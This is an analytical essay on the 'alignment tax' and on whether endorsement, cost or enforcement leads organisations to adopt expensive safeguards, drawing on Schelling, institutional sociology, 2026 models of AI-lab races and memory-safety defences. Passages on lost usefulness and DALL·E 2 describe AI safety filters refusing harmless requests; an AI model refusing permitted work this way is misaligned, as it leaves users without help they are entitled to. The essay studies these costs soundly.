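# Institutional endorsement, cost and the adoption of expensive safety measures

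## What is being claimed and what would test it

Companies that write the most safety-critical aircraft software accept laborious checking that brings the cost of each line of code to roughly $100, according to an estimate in *ESBMC* (2026). Papers We Love's *SoK Eternal War in Memory*, citing a 2013 survey of defences against memory errors, reports that companies writing most other software reject protections that slow a program by more than about 10%.

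One explanation of the difference is that standards bodies (organisations that publish agreed technical rules), regulators and industry custom settle what people expect of a responsible company, and the company then accepts the cost of meeting those expectations. If this is right, an engineer who wants a slow safeguard adopted would do better to persuade a standards body than to speed the safeguard up. Two rival explanations are that organisations adopt only the safeguards that are cheap enough, or that they adopt expensive ones only when somebody can punish them for refusing. The answer has some practical importance for AI researchers, who have proposed safeguards that would multiply the cost of running a system and have to decide whether making them cheaper is the best use of their time.

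### Overhead and its forms

Overhead is how much more the same work costs with a safeguard than without it. Tolerated overhead is the largest overhead an organisation will accept for a given safeguard. The institutional explanation holds that a standards body can raise tolerated overhead, whereas engineers can only reduce the overhead itself.

The cost may be computation, money, delay or lost usefulness. Lost usefulness is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't appear on a bill. For example, a safety filter may mistake a harmless request for a dangerous one, so the AI system refuses it and the user goes without help.

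AI researchers use "alignment tax" or "safety tax" to mean the extra overhead of an aligned or safe AI system compared with an otherwise equal one. (An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what its operators want.) *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and its popularity to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because the overhead includes developer time, computation and lost performance as well as money. According to the same entry, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system if the tax is zero, while at the maximum tax alignment removes everything useful about the system, so the only choice is between an unaligned AI and none.

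Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay circulating by January 2023.

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. Leike proposes to measure it by the extra computation the aligned model needs, when it answers, to win the lost ability back. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.
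- A development tax is the effort of aligning the model: researchers' time, computation, payment to the people who rate its answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT, the version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 had.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a raw model and having one aligned well enough to release. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. With code and data to reuse, OpenAI later got it down to about three.

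Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) had already made much the same distinctions in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asking whether a safe system can compete on performance, cost and date.

Wrongly refused requests count as part of the performance tax. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with cautious safety measures that hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safety measures and gained more users. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways.

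The opening comparison also mixes two kinds of tax. Verification is a development tax, because an aircraft software company pays for it mainly while developing the program. A protection that slows a program down is a performance tax, which affects every user each time the program runs. A company could sensibly accept a large development tax and refuse a small performance tax even if no standards body were involved, so a fair test has to compare measures that impose the same kind of tax.

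It also needs a safeguard that imposes some overhead. In OpenAI's human evaluations, people on average preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given worked examples to imitate. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) On that measure the performance tax was negative, although, as Leike notes, the comparison leaves out content restrictions. Customers' adoption of InstructGPT therefore shows very little about how much overhead they would have tolerated.

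### Paying the tax or reducing it

In a talk at the 2019 Effective Altruism Global conference, published as *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), Christiano separated two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. One is to reduce it through technical work, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms developers already use. The other is to get developers to pay it. According to the EA Forum entry on the subject, this includes persuading individual developers to pay and helping groups of them coordinate so that they all do.

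The AI field's version of the question about standards concerns a "tax", the overhead that a safety measure adds. Technical work can reduce this overhead, and other efforts can raise the amount developers will accept. Technical work only has to bring the overhead down to that amount, not to zero, so the more developers will accept, the less it has to be reduced.

Christiano's distinction does not settle what makes developers pay, however, because "pay" covers both persuasion and binding agreement. When Christiano posted the slides as *AI alignment landscape*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah commented that one of the two jobs of strategy and policy work in the scheme is to improve "our ability to pay technical taxes". A government can do that job by publishing a recommendation or by fining people. Finding out whether endorsement is enough therefore requires separating persuasion from binding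 agreement.

### Overhead that falls on a few actions

Before asking how much overhead an organisation tolerates, one has to ask what the overhead is a percentage of. In June 2026 the researcher Ozzie Gooen, in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, took up the standard objection to safeguards that need a great deal of computation, which is that any AI lab using them would lose out to a cheaper rival. He replied that the objection assumes the lab applies the safeguard to everything. Suppose instead that it applies a safeguard costing 100 times as much to 0.1% of the system's actions, and leaves the rest alone. If an ordinary action costs 1, the average cost becomes

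0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.999 + 0.100 = 1.099

or about 10% more than before. This average over all of a system's work is the blended overhead. In general, if the safeguard covers a share *p* of the work and multiplies its cost by *m*, the blended overhead is *p* × (*m* − 1).

| Share of the work covered | Safeguard costing 10× | Safeguard costing 100× |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% |
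| 10% | 90% | 990% |

The formula also corrects a slip in Leike's essay. He calculates a tax of 4 × 10% = 40% for a model that has to produce four answers on 10% of its tasks. But the model would have produced one answer to each of those tasks anyway, so only three of the four are extra, and the tax is 30%.

As the table shows, Gooen's conclusion is sensitive to the share of work that gets the safeguard. He speaks of reserving costly agents for less than 1% of tasks, and at a full 1% a 100× safeguard almost doubles the total cost. The share also has to be measured by cost, not by number of actions. If the dangerous 0.1% of actions are long jobs that each cost ten times as much as the average ordinary one, the same safeguard adds about 98% to the total. Identifying the dangerous actions also requires checking every action. A company can spread a computing bill over a million actions, but if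 one request is held for a day for review, the user who made it bears the whole delay.

Gooen concedes that risk might be spread across too many tasks for the safeguard to be concentrated on a few, though he doubts it. He expects developers could identify many critical tasks and redesign their work to confine the critical part to a few places, as companies do when they let only a few trusted employees access the bank account.

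Leike reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He considers AI systems that do the research needed to align the next model. If this research would cost 1% of the new model's development budget, a 1,000% tax on it would raise the cost to 11% of that budget. He thinks a 10× or even 100× performance tax could be acceptable for these systems because they do not compete for customers, whereas in a market for AI models "even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive".

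Blended overhead affects how cost should be measured in the dispute about standards. An organisation that seems to tolerate a hundredfold cost may be tolerating a blended overhead of only 10%, which the cost explanation can easily account for.

### Endorsement, enforcement and defaults

People often say that a safeguard spread "because it became the standard". That phrase can describe at least three different events.

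Endorsement is a public statement by a recognised body that a practice is right or expected, with no penalty for ignoring it. An example is a standards body publishing a recommended method without penalising those who don't use it.

Enforcement is a consequence for not adopting a practice, such as loss of market access, a fine, legal liability, or a browser warning shown to a website's visitors. Governments can enforce a practice, and so can gatekeepers, which are organisations that can impose a practice on others who need their product or approval. For example, an app store enforces a protection when it rejects programs that lack it, whether or not any standards body endorses that protection.

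A default is a setting that applies unless someone changes it. If the supplier of a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, switches on a protection by default in the next version, thousands of companies will ship that protection without having weighed its overhead. Counting each of them as an organisation with a high tolerated overhead would be a mistake, because only the supplier made a decision. The figure to examine is the overhead the supplier was willing to impose.

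Endorsement and enforcement can be hard to tell apart. In a 2023 interview transcribed on the podcast directory Podchaser, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI safety standards need someone to persuade the general public of their importance, so that companies are more likely to follow them. That is close to the endorsement explanation. But if companies follow the standards because they fear an angry public will stop buying, they are responding to the threat of a penalty, and it is hard to tell from outside whether that threat or the endorsement influenced them.

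### Three explanations and what each predicts

An organisation adopts a safeguard when the safeguard's overhead is no greater than the organisation will tolerate. The explanations disagree about whether the overhead or the tolerance changes in practice, and why. According to the cost explanation, tolerance stays roughly constant, so adoption increases only when safeguards' overhead falls. The endorsement explanation is that approval by a recognised body raises the overhead organisations will tolerate, and the enforcement explanation is that only a penalty does.

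Leike's essay gives two of these explanations. His enforcement explanation is that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant alignment taxes unless universal standards are enforced. His cost explanation is that even a company with no competitors has reason to avoid an expensive technique, because customers value a weaker model less and each day of delay loses sales.

"Cost" here means the overhead of the safeguard itself. An economist might also count fines as a cost, and in that broader sense enforcement is a special case of cost. But the cost explanation could then fit any outcome, and it would no longer help an engineer decide whether to reduce the safeguard's overhead. Under the narrower definition, the cost explanation can be wrong, and the competing explanations predict different outcomes when one factor changes and the others stay fixed.

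| What changes | If endorsement decides | If cost decides | If enforcement decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recognised body endorses the safeguard | Organisations that had refused it adopt it at the same price | Little happens | Little happens |
| The safeguard becomes much cheaper | Little happens while no body endorses it | Adoption rises | Little happens |
| A gatekeeper starts to penalise refusal | Little happens beyond what endorsement had achieved | Little happens | Adoption rises, even at a high price |

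These are pure versions of the views, and nobody has to hold the same one in every case. Endorsement might double the overhead that companies tolerate and still affect adoption less than a tenfold fall in price would. Supporting the claim that endorsement matters *more* than low cost therefore requires evidence about the size of both effects, not just a case in which endorsement had some effect.

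A single case is also weak evidence of how much overhead companies will tolerate. A company that adopts a safeguard with 30% overhead shows that it tolerates at least 30%, but not what level it would have refused. If engineers cut a safeguard's overhead from 40% to 25% and still nobody adopts it, overhead could still be the reason, because companies may tolerate only 10%. The most informative evidence would be a case where the same organisations refused a safeguard before a change and accepted it afterwards at the same overhead.

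Adoption can be hard to observe because an organisation may announce or certify a practice without carrying it out in daily work, which is called symbolic adoption. The organisation then avoids most of the overhead, but a researcher who counts announcements will wrongly conclude that endorsement has made it willing to accept that overhead.

In real cases, several factors usually change at once. A published standard may lead suppliers to build shared tools, which make the safeguard cheaper. A company may take an endorsement as a sign that a law is coming and comply early. A standards body may also wait to endorse a practice until most of the industry can afford it, in which case affordability led to the endorsement rather than the reverse.

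The two opening cases have the same problem. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) reports that aviation authorities around the world use DO-178C, the main aircraft software standard, to evaluate the software they certify, so an aircraft company meets the endorsement and the enforcement together. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), the survey behind the one-tenth limit, stresses that only defences with reasonable overhead reach users. But it also lists defences that failed because they broke older programs, gave incomplete protection or depended on unreleased tools, so some of them might have gone unused however low their overhead was.

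## Theories of how a standard changes the cost organisations accept

People sometimes refuse a safeguard when the choice is their own but want a rule that makes everyone use it. The economist Thomas Schelling opened his 1973 study of such choices, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, with ice hockey players, citing a 1969 *Newsweek* report published after a hockey stick gravely injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Many players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One said it was foolish to play without a helmet but did so anyway, "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league required helmets, all the players would wear them and nobody would mind. Another Bruin, Don Awrey, announced that he would wear one whatever anybody said, but Schelling reports that he didn't.

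The vote on a helmet rule comes from later versions of the story, not from the 1973 paper. An article in the Taipei Times (2005), for example, says that players left to themselves always skate without helmets but almost always favour the rule in a secret ballot.

### Payoffs and the tipping point

Schelling plots what a person gets from each of two choices as more of the others choose the safe one. He plots no curves for helmets, but the players' remarks fit two of his patterns. The table gives invented payoffs for both, with the same payoff for wearing a helmet in each. Once most others wear helmets, a bare-headed player keeps his edge over them in one pattern and loses most of it in the other, for instance because he is now the one ridiculed.

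| Share of other players in helmets | Helmet | Bare head, edge stays | Bare head, edge fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 3 | 5 | 2 |

If the edge stays, a player gets 2 more by going bare-headed than by wearing a helmet, whatever the others do. So every player goes bare-headed and gets 0, although all of them would get 3 if all wore helmets. Schelling calls this a multiperson prisoner's dilemma. The league can make everyone wear a helmet, but each player gains by taking his off as soon as the referees stop looking, so the league has to keep the penalty for as long as it wants players to wear helmets.

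If the edge fades, players do equally well with or without a helmet when about 67% of the others wear one. Below this tipping point players prefer to go without, and above it they prefer to wear one, so the league can settle with either nobody or everybody wearing a helmet. Once everybody wears one, nobody wants to take it off, so the league needs no penalty. Schelling writes that in cases like this communication may be enough, because people need only expect one another to make the better choice.

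The endorsement and enforcement explanations differ partly on whether adoption usually has a tipping point. A public recommendation can move people past a tipping point if they believe that others will follow it, but it can't do so where none exists. The hockey evidence doesn't settle whether helmet use has one. A player who goes bare-headed because others do may well wear a helmet once they do, but a player who thinks that helmets slow him down has a reason to go without one whatever others do.

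Schelling also observes that a rule can change the payoffs merely by existing. A hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Schelling suspects that motorcyclists wear helmets more gladly in states that require them. In these examples, compulsion removes the embarrassment. If helmets were only recommended, a player who chose to wear one might look as timid as before.

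Hockey players differ in how much they mind wearing a helmet, so partial adoption is possible. In one of Schelling's examples, a safe choice spreads by itself once about 20% of people have made it, then stops at 40%, although a group of up to 80% could gain by making it together. If 40% of firms in an industry use a safeguard, adoption may therefore have stopped permanently.

### An adoption rule with invented numbers

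The same reasoning applies to a firm that is deciding whether to accept a safeguard's overhead. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A firm adopts the safeguard if

c(1 + k(1 − q)) ≤ b + pF

Here *c* is the overhead and *q* is the share of rivals that adopt. The competitive penalty *k* measures how much worse the overhead becomes for a firm whose rivals don't bear it, since they can undercut its price or release products sooner. On the right, *b* is the firm's own benefit from the safeguard, such as fewer accidents or more trust from customers. The last term is the expected sanction, which is the probability *p* of being caught without the safeguard multiplied by the penalty *F*.

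Dividing both sides by the bracket gives the tolerated overhead:

(b + pF) / (1 + k(1 − q))

Suppose *b* = 6, *k* = 3 and there is initially no sanction. If no rival adopts, the firm tolerates an overhead of 6 / 4 = 1.5. If all its rivals adopt, the bracket falls to 1 and the firm tolerates an overhead of 6. Adding an expected sanction of 6 raises this to 12, eight times the original figure, although the firm and the safeguard haven't changed.

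| Overhead | Rivals that must adopt first, no sanction | Rivals that must adopt first, sanction of 6 | Sanction that would move a firm acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 0 |
| 2 | 33% | none | 2 |
| 4 | 83% | 33% | 10 |
| 10 | no share is enough | 93% | 34 |

Each of the three explanations is right over some range of overhead. Below 1.5, cost alone explains adoption, because a firm gains by adopting even if no rival does. Between 1.5 and 6, a firm adopts if it expects enough rivals to do the same, so a standards body can succeed by changing those expectations, without punishing anybody. Above 6, a firm refuses even if every rival has adopted, unless it faces a sanction.

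Endorsement can raise *b* without a sanction if customers or colleagues think better of a firm that follows a recognised standard. A rise from 6 to 10 would sustain even the safeguard that costs 10. The inequality therefore can't refute the endorsement explanation, but it shows how large an effect endorsement would need to have at each level of overhead.

The right-hand column of the table shows how much harder it is to start adoption than to keep it going. With an overhead of 10, an expected sanction of 4 is enough to keep a firm using the measure once all its rivals have adopted it, but the first firm to adopt would need an expected sanction of 34. A regulator can avoid needing the larger sanction by setting one adoption date for the whole industry, if firms believe their rivals will meet it.

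Reducing the overhead of a safety measure helps even when it isn't enough to make firms adopt the measure. If engineers cut the overhead from 10 to 7, firms still refuse without a sanction, but the sanction needed to keep them complying falls from 4 to 1, which is probably much easier to pass in a legislature.

### Conformity and its price

Economists usually assume that a firm works out for itself how it benefits from a safeguard. Sociologists of organisations have asked where the firm gets its idea of a proper safeguard. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt formal structures, such as departments, procedures and job titles, because society regards them as signs of a well-run organisation. Conforming brings organisations support and resources and improves their chances of survival, whether or not the structures make the work more efficient.

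When the approved structure does get in the way of the work, Meyer and Rowan expect organisations to separate the two. A hospital might set up a quality committee while its wards carry on as before. This symbolic adoption lets the hospital gain *b* while incurring much less than *c*. Their theory thus predicts that endorsement will spread the outward form of an expensive safeguard, but gives much less reason to expect the safeguard itself to spread.

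In a 1983 article, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell distinguished three kinds of pressure that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that an organisation depends on. Imitative pressure arises when managers are unsure what works and copy a firm that seems successful. Professional pressure comes through shared training and professional associations, which teach engineers or doctors in different organisations the same idea of good practice.

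Institutional theory covers both coercive pressure, which includes enforcement as defined in this comparison, and professional pressure, which is close to endorsement. A researcher can therefore find strong support for the theory in a case where a penalty alone caused the adoption. Imitation can also spread a practice that no recognised body has endorsed.

### City governments and hospitals

In an early test published in 1983, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker followed the adoption of civil service reform by American cities between 1880 and 1935. The reform replaced political patronage with procedures such as competitive examinations, so politicians who adopted it gave up jobs they could have handed to supporters. Some states required their cities to adopt it and others let each city decide, so Tolbert and Zucker could compare the two.

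Cities adopted the reform quickly where the state required it and gradually where it didn't. Among cities that were free to choose, characteristics such as the share of residents born abroad predicted early adoption but not late adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters used the reform to deal with their own problems, while late adopters took it up because it had become the accepted form of city government.

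The difference in speed supports the enforcement explanation, although the states that passed such laws may also have had cities that were readier for reform. The evidence for endorsement comes from the late adopters and is weaker. Tolbert and Zucker infer the influence of legitimacy from the fact that city characteristics stopped predicting adoption. That could also happen because the remaining cities resembled one another, or because the reform had become cheaper once a city could copy its neighbour's examinations and rulebook. A direct test would need to measure what the reform cost each city.

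*Customization Or Conformity* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) came closer to measuring what organisations lose by conforming. It combined surveys and archival records from more than 2,700 US hospitals to study total quality management, a programme for reducing errors and improving performance. Early adopters tailored the programme to their needs and gained efficiency, while later adopters took up its standard form and gained legitimacy.

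The study also used data on which hospitals belonged to the same alliance or hospital system. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Customization or conformity*, one hypothesis was that adoption by a hospital's partners would make its own programme less standard if it adopted early and more standard if it adopted late. Another was that closer conformity would go with more legitimacy and less efficiency. The summary reports strong support for the framework as a whole.

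If late adopters did give up efficiency to gain standing, they accepted an overhead that the programme's practical benefits did not justify, as the endorsement explanation predicts. But Westphal and his colleagues didn't assign hospitals to adopt early or late, and a poorly managed hospital might both wait longer and copy more. Legitimacy can also affect a hospital's income. A hospital that conforms to satisfy an accrediting body or a funder is responding to a gatekeeper, even if its managers say they are following good practice.

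*The Sequence of Isomorphism* (2021) later found the same order of motives in two other sets of survey data, on quality management in higher education and health care. Early adopters were more likely to have practical reasons, and late adopters to have institutional ones. Neither this study nor the hospital study varied the price of the practice while holding its endorsement fixed, so they are evidence that conformity matters but not that it matters more than cost.

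### When customers bear the accidents

Two models from 2026 apply the economic reasoning to AI companies, but their conclusions about competition are nearly opposite because they are based on different risks.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. His example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. When an accident happens, the agency loses money or reputation, and the provider suffers no direct loss. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk.

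The decisions come in four steps. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety, for instance on collecting extra training data. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. Each firm then decides how much safety work to add and, finally, how much to produce. Tsoy works backwards from the last step, so that each company takes into account how the others will respond.

In this model, competition generally leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so part of its gain is a loss to them. A firm's best level of safety spending also doesn't depend on what its rivals spend, so the competitive penalty *k* in the inequality would be zero. However, having more rivals also leaves each firm with less profit, which reduces the amount of safety spending that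 is worthwhile for it.

The provider is more likely to spend too little on safety. Its safety work helps every firm at once, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. Critics of the software market make a similar point about companies that could prevent memory errors. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety work, but they cannot do so through the bargaining.

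Tsoy then adds regulation. A minimum safety level below what firms already choose changes nothing. A higher minimum raises safety spending but reduces profits, and if the regulator sets it too high, firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Larger fines for accidents also raise safety spending and reduce profits. Subsidies raise both, but the government has to pay for them.

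Two assumptions limit what these results imply about how much overhead organisations tolerate. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, so no firm can pretend to comply. He also assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful, because companies have already chosen the best balance between safety and usefulness and the extra data only bring them closer to it. The overhead therefore includes only the safety work itself, and his analysis leaves out safeguards that refuse harmless requests.

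### When every lab bears the catastrophe

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs competing for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it develops advanced AI first. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its systems more capable. A catastrophe caused by any lab would destroy the value of all of them. Slower development leaves more time for safety research before the systems become dangerous, so the overhead of safety in this model is delay.

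Gan calculates how much safety a month's delay must buy before a lab will accept it. He measures this by the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. With *N* labs, the required fall is *r* per month of delay under a common rule that binds them all, and for a lab in a race it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), *κ* is the advantage of arriving a month earlier and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, a racing lab requires

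3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

This is 33 times the 0.25% that is enough under the common rule. The first term is three times *r* because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. The second reflects each lab's fear of losing the prize. A common rule removes that fear because all the labs slow down together and their chances of winning stay the same.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
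|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab restrains itself to 0.06% | 35% at the two rivals | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under the unlimited common rule. So the same three labs, facing the same danger, would accept 51 more months of delay if the rule bound all of them.

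A single lab that slows down as much as it would under the common rule achieves only 27% of the rule's reduction in risk, because its two rivals continue to endanger everybody. Schelling described the same problem among whalers, where no group that limits its catch can benefit if enough others hunt without limit. He contrasted this with a lighthouse, which a large enough group of shipowners can gain from paying for, however many others use its light for free. A safeguard that protects only the company that adopts it is more like the lighthouse in this respect, so a rule that covers only some companies can work much better for such a safeguard than for a slowdown.

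Gan finds that, near the point where all labs behave alike, rivals respond to partial restraint by slowing down if the prize is large relative to what each lab would keep anyway, and by speeding up if it is smaller. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of an earlier model by its author with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, similarly warns that subsidising a safety-conscious developer may lead its competitors to take more risks to catch up. Cheaper computing power doesn't reliably help either, since developers can spend the saving on performance. The summary suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better than a general price change.

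In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold because each lab could gain by breaking it, as in the version of the hockey game where a player without a helmet keeps his advantage. A requirement to spend more on safety holds better but leaves the labs free to compete on speed. When Gan raises every lab's safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. He therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race.

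These results are not evidence that real labs are in such a race. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and he took the 75% risk from another group's worked example. With a starting risk of 25%, a racing lab requires 6.9 times as much safety per month of delay as the common rule does, rather than 33 times. The model also leaves out labs' income from customers during the race and their need to protect their reputations. Endorsement might work through that income and those reputations, so its failure in the model is partly a result of leaving them out.

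### Evasion

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the size of the overhead matters even when sanctions are strong. When the law requires everyone to pay a tax, he says, more people will comply with a rate of 0.1% than with a rate of 80%, other things being equal. People weigh the tax against the drawbacks of evading it, such as hiring lawyers, risking a fine or prison, getting bad publicity or moving abroad, and at 80% they are more likely to find evasion worthwhile. Byrnes thinks research on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) would be especially hard to police, because a group could do it in a hidden basement or a secret military base.

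The adoption inequality assumes that a firm either adopts the safeguard or openly refuses, so it needs a small change to allow for faked adoption. Suppose that the firm's whole benefit *b* comes from the trust of customers who can't tell real adoption from fake. The firm keeps *b* if it fakes adoption, so it adopts honestly only if the expected sanction alone covers the overhead. If all its rivals adopt, a sanction of 6 still secures honest adoption of a safeguard that costs 1 or 4. At a cost of 10 the firm fakes adoption, although under the original inequality it would adopt at a cost of up to 12.

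The best reply to Byrnes is that compliance also depends on how easily outsiders can check it. If the penalty for faking a safeguard is 12 and inspectors catch nine in ten fakes, the expected penalty is 10.8, so firms adopt even a safeguard that costs 10. If inspectors catch only one in ten, the expected penalty is 1.2, and firms fake a safeguard that costs 2. An expensive safeguard that inspectors can verify may therefore achieve more real adoption than one that costs a fifth as much but leaves no evidence for them to check.

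Byrnes accepts that this matters and treats it as a separate quality of a safeguard, to pursue alongside low cost. The reply does give engineers a second way to help, by making a safeguard easier to verify when they can't make it cheaper. It works less well against a company that moves its research beyond the inspectors' reach. Whether a company moves depends on how the overhead compares with the customers, staff and suppliers it would lose by leaving.

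## Software defences compared by overhead and adoption

The models do not show how much overhead companies accept in practice. Defences against memory errors help to show this, because researchers have proposed dozens of them, measured how much most of them slow a program down and recorded which ones reached ordinary users. These defences also provide the strongest evidence for the cost explanation.

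### Memory errors and the checks that stop them

In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, a program that has reserved room for ten characters can write an eleventh, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Engineers call this a spatial error. By sending an overlong message, an attacker may be able to overwrite a return address, the place the program goes back to when it finishes its current function, and so take control of the program. A temporal error occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already released, which may now hold something else. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025), in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, attribute about two thirds of the critical vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers to memory errors, a share that has barely changed in two decades.

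A run-time check tests whether a memory access falls within the limits of the data and halts the program if it does not. SoftBound, a research system from 2009, records the first and last valid address of each piece of data and looks them up whenever the program follows a pointer (a stored memory address). Programs follow pointers constantly, so SoftBound slows them by 67% on average.

A stack cookie adds much less overhead because it checks much less. The compiler places a random number between a function's data and its return address, and the program checks once, as the function ends, whether the number has changed. This detects an overflow that overwrites the number, but not an attacker who can write directly to the return address.

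### The ten per cent rule

The 10% limit on tolerated overhead comes from Szekeres and colleagues, who compared defences by strength, speed and compatibility with existing programs and noted which were in use. Some people in industry preferred an average overhead below 5%, which was also a limit in the rules of Microsoft's BlueHat Prize, a contest for new defences.

The table gives some of their cases. Address randomisation loads a program at unpredictable locations, so an attacker doesn't know where to make it jump. A shadow stack keeps a second copy of the return addresses for comparison. Write integrity testing lets each instruction change only the data it should. The last three defences check for accesses outside valid memory.

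| Defence | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In use in 2013 | Compatibility problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cookies | 0% | 5% | yes | none |
| Address randomisation, libraries only | 0% | 0% | yes | needs movable code |
| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | no | error handling |
| Address randomisation, whole program (32-bit) | 10% | 26% | no | needs movable code |
| Write integrity testing | 10% | 25% | no | older libraries, separately built parts |
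| Baggy Bounds Checking | 60% | 127% | no | none |
| SoftBound | 67% | 150% | no | older libraries |
| AddressSanitizer | 73% | not given | for testing only | not given |

Every defence in use had an average overhead of about zero, and the lowest average among the unused ones was 5%. The limit for adoption could therefore lie anywhere between the two, and these figures don't show that it is 10%. The figures are also rough, because they come from each tool's own developers, who used different machines and test programs.

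The defences differed in compatibility as well as speed. Szekeres and his colleagues considered the overhead of write integrity testing low and blamed its failure on compatibility problems. They gave the same explanation for control-flow integrity, which restricts where a program can jump and had an overhead of about 16% in its original form. Slowdown figures don't show whether a defence will crash a customer's old library.

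Address randomisation on Linux is better evidence that overhead limits adoption, because the technique and its compatibility problem were the same on 32-bit and 64-bit machines. Most Linux distributions randomised the addresses of libraries, which added no overhead, but left the main program at a fixed address, because randomising it slowed programs by about 10% on 32-bit machines. The overhead was much lower on 64-bit machines, and Ubuntu, a popular distribution, made whole-program randomisation the default on 64-bit PCs in 2016. This is what one would expect if the overhead fell while distributors' tolerance for it stayed the same.

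Low overhead doesn't always lead to adoption, however. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026), in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, point out that Nvidia's graphics processors still lack basic memory protections that have been standard on ordinary processors for over two decades. Some of those protections add almost no overhead on an ordinary processor. Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Software Compartmentalization*, studied a defence that divides a program into parts with limited privileges, so that an attacker who compromises one part doesn't control the rest. When mainstream developers use it at all, they mostly rely on old, heavyweight mechanisms rather than newer ones from research. Familiarity and ease of use may therefore matter more to them than speed.

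Tolerance for a slowdown also depends on who experiences it. Szekeres and his colleagues described AddressSanitizer and Valgrind's Memcheck as perhaps the most widely used tools for finding memory errors, although Memcheck makes a program run ten times slower. Engineers accept this because they run the tools during testing, so customers never notice the slowdown.

Some of the rejected ideas have come into use since 2013. Watson and colleagues list control-flow integrity and protected stacks among current best practices. Much of the change is due to hardware, as chip makers have since built several defences into their processors. Szekeres and his colleagues had dismissed new processor features as unrealistic and considered only software defences. The 2013 survey ended with the hope that experiments with slower protections might "lift the performance threshold people impose on security". Engineers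 have mostly brought the overhead below that threshold instead.

### The Meltdown and Spectre patches

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of attack that exploit how processors work ahead. To save time, a processor starts on instructions that will probably be needed and discards the results if they turn out not to be. The discarded work affects how long later memory accesses take, and an attacker can infer secret data from these timings. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory on most Intel processors.

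The main Meltdown patch hides most of the operating system's memory while a program is running. The processor must then switch between two maps of memory whenever the program calls the operating system, so programs that make more calls slow down more. Red Hat, a Linux supplier, measured slowdowns of 8–19% for databases that handle many small transactions, 3–7% for database analysis and 2–5% for scientific computing.

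Linux developers turned the patch on by default for affected processors, and Microsoft did the same for Windows PCs. On Windows Server, administrators had to enable the protection themselves, and Microsoft advised them to weigh security against speed.

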